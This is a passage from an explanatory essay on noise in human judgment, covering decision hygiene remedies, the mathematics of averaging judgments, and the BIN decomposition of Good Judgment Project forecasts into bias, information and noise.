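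This hardly affects the audits, in which many professionals simply answer the same question. It matters more for the book's explanations and remedies, where researchers can easily mistake chance for an effect in a small study. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that the book was "still green, not ripe", because at 87 he did not have the 15 years he would normally have spent on the topic.

### Decision hygiene

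The remedies are called decision hygiene. Sibony compares them to hand-washing, which prevents infections without anyone learning which ones. An organisation likewise doesn't learn which errors the remedies prevented, so it can't judge them by experience alone and has to repeat the audit or run an experiment.

One procedure is to collect independent judgments before a discussion and then average them. Hospitals already hold meetings at which several specialists discuss a cancer patient. Usually one person prepares the case and the others come to agree with that person. Wahid and colleagues suggest that each specialist write down a recommendation beforehand, though they acknowledge the demands on clinicians' time. Kahneman pointed out that such a meeting could also serve as a noise audit.

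Another decision hygiene technique is to control the order in which people receive information and form impressions. Kahneman argues that people jump to conclusions early and then look for facts that confirm them. If they first answer separate factual questions, an early impression is less likely to influence the rest of their judgement.

The mediating assessments protocol combines several of these ideas for decisions with many dimensions, such as hiring someone or buying a company. The group lists the dimensions in advance, assesses each one separately, and postpones its overall judgment until the end. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* includes the protocol and suggests that researchers turned to such methods because reducing cognitive bias in real decisions had proved too hard.

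Relative scales address the problem that people use the same number to mean different things. Sibony said that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects performance. Two managers may disagree about whether Julia deserves a 4 for relationship skills, but they will probably agree on whether she is better than Claudia. Clancy and colleagues found that judges also differ in how severe they consider the same sentence. When prison, supervision and fines were combined into one measure of severity, these differences accounted for 39 percent of the variance. They suggested that guidelines might set exchange rates between the three.

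Rules and algorithms reduce noise the most, since they remove it altogether. Sibony accepted that an algorithm trained on biased human judgments could reproduce their bias, but he favoured checking algorithms over rejecting them all.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Averaging is the one procedure whose benefit follows from mathematics. Write each person's error as the bias *b* plus an individual deviation *dᵢ*. The error of an average of *n* judgments is then

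*b* + (*d*₁ + … + *dₙ*) / *n*

If the deviations are independent and each has variance *s*², their average has variance *s*²/*n*, so the expected squared error is *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Averaging divides noise squared by *n* and does not change bias.

| Judgments averaged | Bias² | Noise² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 104 |

Averaging *n* independent judgements divides noise by the square root of *n*, so it takes four people to halve it and 25 to cut it to a fifth.

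In practice, people who judge the same file also share errors. Suppose underwriters have no bias on average across their cases, but rely on the same credit reports, which are too favourable to some firms and too harsh on others. If this shared error has a variance of 30 and each underwriter's own error has a variance of 70, one underwriter's MSE is 100. An average of four has an MSE of 30 + 70/4 = 47.5, and adding more underwriters can't bring it below 30. An audit wouldn't reveal the shared error, because a misleading report shifts everyone's premium for that firm in the same direction.

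The fingerprint study gives an idea of how much a second opinion helps. When examiners had wrongly excluded a matching print, they repeated the mistake in 30 percent of the retests. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner, working independently, would have repeated it only 19 percent of the time.

### An experimental test

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested five ways of getting people to revise their judgments. They recruited 643 Americans online, who practised on ten Manhattan apartments with known prices and then estimated the prices of 30 others. Two groups then reviewed their estimates one by one, and one of these also saw the predictions of a statistical model trained on real prices. The other three groups compared pairs of apartments chosen by a program. One group saw random pairs, while the other two saw pairs that the participant had probably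 ranked differently from most people. The program told one of these two groups about the conflict.

| Method of review | Fall in average error | Fall in average distance from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One by one, with model's prediction | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| Random pairs | $400 | −$7,800 |
| Selected pairs | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| Selected pairs, conflict explained | $28,100 | $26,300 |

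Reviewing estimates one by one or in random pairs did not significantly improve accuracy or agreement. The model's prediction had by far the largest effect, unsurprisingly, since everyone saw the same fairly accurate number. A poor model could have produced just as much agreement on wrong prices.

The selected pairs are more interesting because the program was trained only on other people's comparisons, not true prices. An organisation could use the same method where true values are unavailable, but could then check only agreement, not accuracy. The method worked here partly because the majority was usually right about which apartment cost more.

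The evidence on relative scales is mixed. Comparing two apartments helped only when someone had chosen a revealing pair, although participants who compared pairs could revise only some of their estimates. They also still had to give prices in dollars, so the experiment did not test Sibony's proposal to replace ratings with rankings.

Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that reducing noise would "almost certainly" reduce bias as well. Bias did fall in this experiment, where participants had initially underestimated prices and the reviews reduced the underestimation. But reducing noise doesn't necessarily reduce bias, since averaging judgments makes them less noisy without changing their average error.

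Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied amateurs and did not test independent judgments before a discussion, the sequencing of information or the mediating assessments protocol. The case for sequencing and the protocol therefore rests on psychological reasoning and the kind of research that Sood criticises. Averaging has stronger support, but how much it helps depends on how many errors an organisation's professionals share.

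### What the remedies cost

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein do not want organisations to eliminate all noise. They concede that strict rules can waste what an individual judge knows about a case and deprive people of the sense that a decision is theirs. They blame the second problem for the fate of the US federal sentencing guidelines, which had reduced noise but which many judges resented. Wahid and colleagues have the same worry about applying medical guidelines to unusual cases.

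Sibony also accepts that reducing noise is sometimes not worth the money, though he thinks it probably is when one company is deciding how much to offer for another. For routine work, the returns shrink quickly. If bias and noise are both 10, going from one underwriter per file to four lowers the MSE by 75. Adding four more lowers it by only 12.5, and the insurer would do better to spend that money on finding out why its premiums are too high or too low.

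## What forecasting tournaments show about bias, information and noise

In a forecasting tournament, the answer to every question is known within months, so researchers can measure bias as well as noise. They can also randomly assign people to different conditions and see which kind of error falls. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues did this in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Its thousands of volunteers competed from 2011 to 2015 in geopolitical tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. The paper's BIN model adds how much the forecaster knows as a third component, alongside bias and noise.

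### Scoring a probability

The **Brier score** of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90 percent forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Averaged over many forecasts, the Brier score is a mean squared error, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

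Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters couldn't improve by saying something they didn't believe. (His own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice as large.) If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, she can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

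The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she thinks rain is 70 percent likely, her expected squared error is 0.21 if she says 70 percent and 0.30 if she says 100 percent.

The true value here is the outcome. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), an earlier paper in the same line of work, takes this approach to avoid the disputed idea that an event has a "true" probability. Even a faultless forecaster therefore has some error unless she knows the future, and the error equation has no separate term for that error.

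### Two coins

Satopää and colleagues explain their model with a game in which a researcher repeatedly tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability that both tosses are heads. Forecaster A sees the first toss, and forecaster B sees neither toss. B should always say 25 percent, while A should say 0 percent after a tail and 50 percent after a head. Both do the best they can with what they know, and their average Brier scores are 0.125 for A and 0.188 for B. The average for the pair is 0.156.

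Their forecasts always differ by 25 points, which an auditor would record as noise. Applying the error equation to each round and averaging the results splits the 0.156 into squared noise of 0.016 and squared bias of 0.141. Yet neither forecaster leans towards heads or tails or varies at random. They disagree because A knows something that B doesn't, and most of the "bias" is the unpredictability of the coin.

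Getting rid of the disagreement can therefore help or hurt.

| What both forecasters report | Noise² between them | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Their own forecasts | 0.016 | 0.156 |
| B's forecast | 0 | 0.188 |
| The average of the two | 0 | 0.141 |
| A's forecast | 0 | 0.125 |

If both adopt B's forecast, they agree perfectly but do worse than before, because they no longer use A's information. In the error equation, this loss of information appears as an increase in bias.

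Information gets its own term if one looks at a forecaster's record over many rounds. The average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes equals the squared difference between their means, plus both variances, minus twice their covariance. If information is the covariance, and noise is whatever variance in the forecasts is left after subtracting it, then

Brier score = variance of outcomes + bias² − information + noise

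In the coin game the outcomes have a variance of 0.188. A has information of 0.063 and no noise, which gives her a Brier score of 0.125. A third forecaster, C, is told two results, but doesn't realise that only one comes from the real pair and the other from an unrelated toss. She says 100 percent if she hears two heads and 0 otherwise. She is right on average, since she says 100 percent a quarter of the time, and her information is the same as A's. But her forecasts vary much more than A's, so she has noise of 0.125 and a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the score of B, who knows nothing.

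### The hidden variable

Bias and noise are hard to separate on a scale bounded by 0 and 1. Satopää and colleagues describe a forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly believes that heads come up 60 percent of the time, so she forecasts either 0 or 60 percent. Her only fault is bias, but the formula above would also assign her noise of 0.015, because her mistaken belief spreads her forecasts further apart as well as raising their average.

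The BIN model avoids this by working on a scale with no ends. Behind each event is a hidden variable *Z\**, the sum of everything that makes the event more or less likely, and the event happens if *Z\** is above zero. It follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and its mean depends on how often such events happen. Each forecaster has an impression *Z* of this variable, which also follows a bell curve. Then:

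- bias is the mean of *Z* minus the mean of *Z\**;
- information, *γ*, is the covariance of *Z* with *Z\**, from 0 for complete ignorance to 1 for knowing everything;
- noise, *δ*, is the variance of *Z* minus *γ*.

The forecaster reports the probability Φ(*Z* / √(1 − *γ*)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. Noise here is a variance, while in the book it is a standard deviation.

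The formula for the reported probability makes the strong assumption that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without this assumption, researchers could not estimate either one. Suppose C learns that one of her two results is irrelevant, but not which. She should now say 50 percent after two heads, 25 percent after one and 0 after none. Those forecasts have no noise and half of A's information, so a researcher who saw only the forecasts would conclude that C knew less than she did, and would never detect the irrelevant toss. Satopää and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people who want a low Brier score will already have corrected any errors they know about.

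The model also needs many events to distinguish bias from noise. Nobody can say which of the two affected Nate Silver's 70 percent forecast of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016, because it concerned a single event. Over a hundred questions, bias and noise produce different patterns, provided that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that the questions are roughly independent.

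### What improved the forecasts

Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no tournament questions that were open for at most 180 days, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, so positive bias means expecting too much change. Their main results concern forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, with 87 to 191 questions in each comparison.

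The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability, and some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts. Each year it named the most accurate 2 percent superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the following year.

| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained → trained | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
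| Trained forecasters, alone → in teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Untrained individuals → superforecasters | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 | 0.19 → 0.08 |

The tutorial in the first row taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and warned them about overconfidence and other cognitive biases. It reduced noise by 0.21 (about 12 percent if one takes the standard deviation, as the book does) but barely changed bias or information. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the researchers had expected it to work by reducing the cognitive biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers. Someone who understands that 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, and 90 percent only 9 to 1, will probably use the two more consistently.

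Teamwork reduced forecasters' bias and noise and increased the information they used. Team members had instructions to challenge one another and avoid groupthink, so this is not evidence that meetings in general improve forecasts.

The untrained individuals in the last row were in much the same position as forecaster C. Change happened on about a fifth of the questions, so anyone who knew that rate and answered 20 percent every time would have scored about 0.16. The untrained individuals scored 0.19. They had some information about the individual questions, but their bias and noise added more to their error than that information removed.

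The figures for superforecasters need more caution because the project chose these forecasters for their accuracy, not at random. A very noisy forecaster could hardly have been accurate enough to reach the top 2 percent, so the project partly selected for low noise. The comparison describes excellent forecasters but doesn't show how much an organisation would gain by putting its best people together. The superforecasters' smaller bias is also less certain than their lower noise, since the 95 percent interval for the difference in bias includes zero.

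Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before the questions closed. Noise remained important throughout, while bias mattered more early on and information more towards the end. About ten days before closing, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, apparently because they pushed their forecasts too close to zero. They may have been gambling for a higher rank. Someone who believes that an event has a 5 percent chance but reports 0.5 percent gets a slightly better score 19 times out of 20, even though her expected score is slightly worse. If so, those forecasters knew that their reports were distorted, whereas the model assumes that forecasters are unaware of such distortions.

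### Dividing the credit

One can estimate how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise by changing bias, information and noise one at a time and recording how far the Brier score falls with each change, but the estimate depends on the order of the changes.

If a group with no information randomly forecasts either 0 or 100 percent for an event with a 50 percent chance, its Brier score is 0.5. Giving the group perfect information first doesn't improve the score, because the noise keeps the forecasts random. Removing the noise then lowers the score to 0, so the whole improvement is attributed to noise. If the noise is removed first, the group always forecasts 50 percent and scores 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 is attributed to information. Because the split depends on the order, Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, which attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125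 to information. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among members of a team. With bias as a third component, there are six orders.

On this basis, less noise reduced the untrained individuals' score by 23.5 percent, less bias reduced it by 15.0 percent and more information reduced it by 8.1 percent. Lower noise therefore accounts for half of the superforecasters' advantage. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, Satopää gives 50 percent as a rule of thumb for the project's improvements generally, but the published shares range from about 45 percent for teamwork among trained forecasters to nearly 90 percent for training individuals.

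The percentages refer to the scores that the fitted model predicts. With the published estimates, the formula gives about 0.24 for the untrained individuals and 0.13 for the superforecasters, compared with actual scores of 0.19 and 0.08. The formula gets the gap between the groups right but understates the accuracy of both.

Satopää and colleagues write that eliminating noise would cut the control groups' Brier scores by roughly half, and eliminating bias would cut them by a quarter. These too are Shapley values, which average over different orders of making the improvements, including some in which the forecasters have already lost their bias or become omniscient before the noise is removed. An organisation that removed only noise would gain less. For the untrained individuals in the last comparison, the same formula gives a fall of about 40 percent from removing all the noise and about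 14 percent from removing all the bias. So "half" is too high for noise on its own, but the effect of noise relative to bias is even larger than the published shares suggest.

### What the model counts as noise

Suppose the right forecast is 30 percent on half of the questions and 70 percent on the rest, but every forecaster in a group says 10 and 90 percent. They are all equally overconfident. A noise audit would find no noise, because they agree on every question. Under the BIN definitions they have no bias, because their average forecast is 50 percent and half of the events happen. The excess variance in their forecasts counts as noise, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could correct it by moving each forecast halfway towards 50 percent.

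Satopää and colleagues deliberately reserve "bias" for probabilities that are too high or too low overall, and they point out that random error also makes forecasts too extreme. If the tutorial cured some people of overconfidence, the improvement would therefore appear in their model as a reduction in noise. So the training result doesn't show that debiasing failed, or that the trained forecasters agreed with one another more. Advisor Perspectives' *Understanding Our Dismal Ability to Forecast* (2021) criticizes Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein for mentioning overconfidence only very briefly in *Noise*. Some of the noise measured in the tournament evidence for their thesis may be overconfidence.

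Noise in the model is also a remainder, so it can include systematic effects that the model leaves out. Satopää and colleagues admit this and offer several checks. The method recovered the right values from simulated data. They also ran a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer programs playing a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some participants saw more rounds. Others saw a record with a few moves changed, either at random or only from cooperation to betrayal. The estimates for information, noise and bias reflected these differences.

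Lower noise isn't the main source of improvement for every forecaster. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Satopää and Tetlock, used the same method to analyze a language model trained on about 7,000 questions about news events, with five different scoring rules as the reward, and tested on another 965. Lower bias made the largest contribution in 14 of the 15 estimates. With the Brier score as the reward, lower bias reduced the language model's Brier score by 5.8 percent, more information by 3.7 percent and lower noise by only 0.4 percent. These results are little evidence about people, but they make it harder to dismiss the Good Judgment Project result as a product of the method.

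An older method, the lens model, provides some independent support. Researchers using it compare how people use a set of clues with how well those clues predict the outcome. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* reports that in such research, inconsistent use of the clues typically limits human judgment more than cognitive bias does.

### Averaging forecasts

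If much of the error in individual forecasts is noise, averaging them should help, by the same arithmetic that applies to underwriters. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, tested this on the same tournaments and found that simple averaging works "almost entirely by reducing noise". For untrained individuals 30 days before resolution, the reduction in noise lowered the Brier score by about 0.07, while greater bias and less information raised it by about 0.02, for a net improvement of 0.05.

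The extra bias is another case of random error pulling estimates towards 50 percent, since estimates near 0 have more room to err upwards than downwards. Satopää and colleagues recommend averaging forecasts on the unbounded scale that the BIN model uses and then converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of 2 and 30 percent is 16 percent, but this method gives about 10 percent. In the tournament data, it reduced noise and left bias and information roughly unchanged.

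Information is the harder problem, because any kind of average treats disagreement as noise. Suppose an event happens only if two fair coins both land heads, and two forecasters each see a different coin. If both see heads, each says 50 percent and so does their average, although between them they know that the event has happened. Over all possible tosses, averaging lowers their average Brier score from 0.125 to 0.094, but pooling what they saw would lower it to 0.

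Prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, came closer to this. They reduced bias and noise and increased information, and they gained more information than any formula that worked without past results, though the comparison used only one year of data. A more complex statistical method, which estimates how much of the disagreement is noise, also improved all three. It did less well with people who had already talked to one another, because it counted some of their remaining noise as private knowledge. For superforecasters, averaging did about as well as any other method until shortly before a question closed, which suggests that they had little left to learn from one another.

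Satopää and colleagues suggest that organisations that want to average forecasts should first give everyone the same facts. In the coin game, A would tell B about the first toss. Both would then make the same forecast and score 0.125, so averaging would change nothing. This fits the advice to collect independent judgments before a discussion, as long as A tells B only what she saw, not what she concluded from it.
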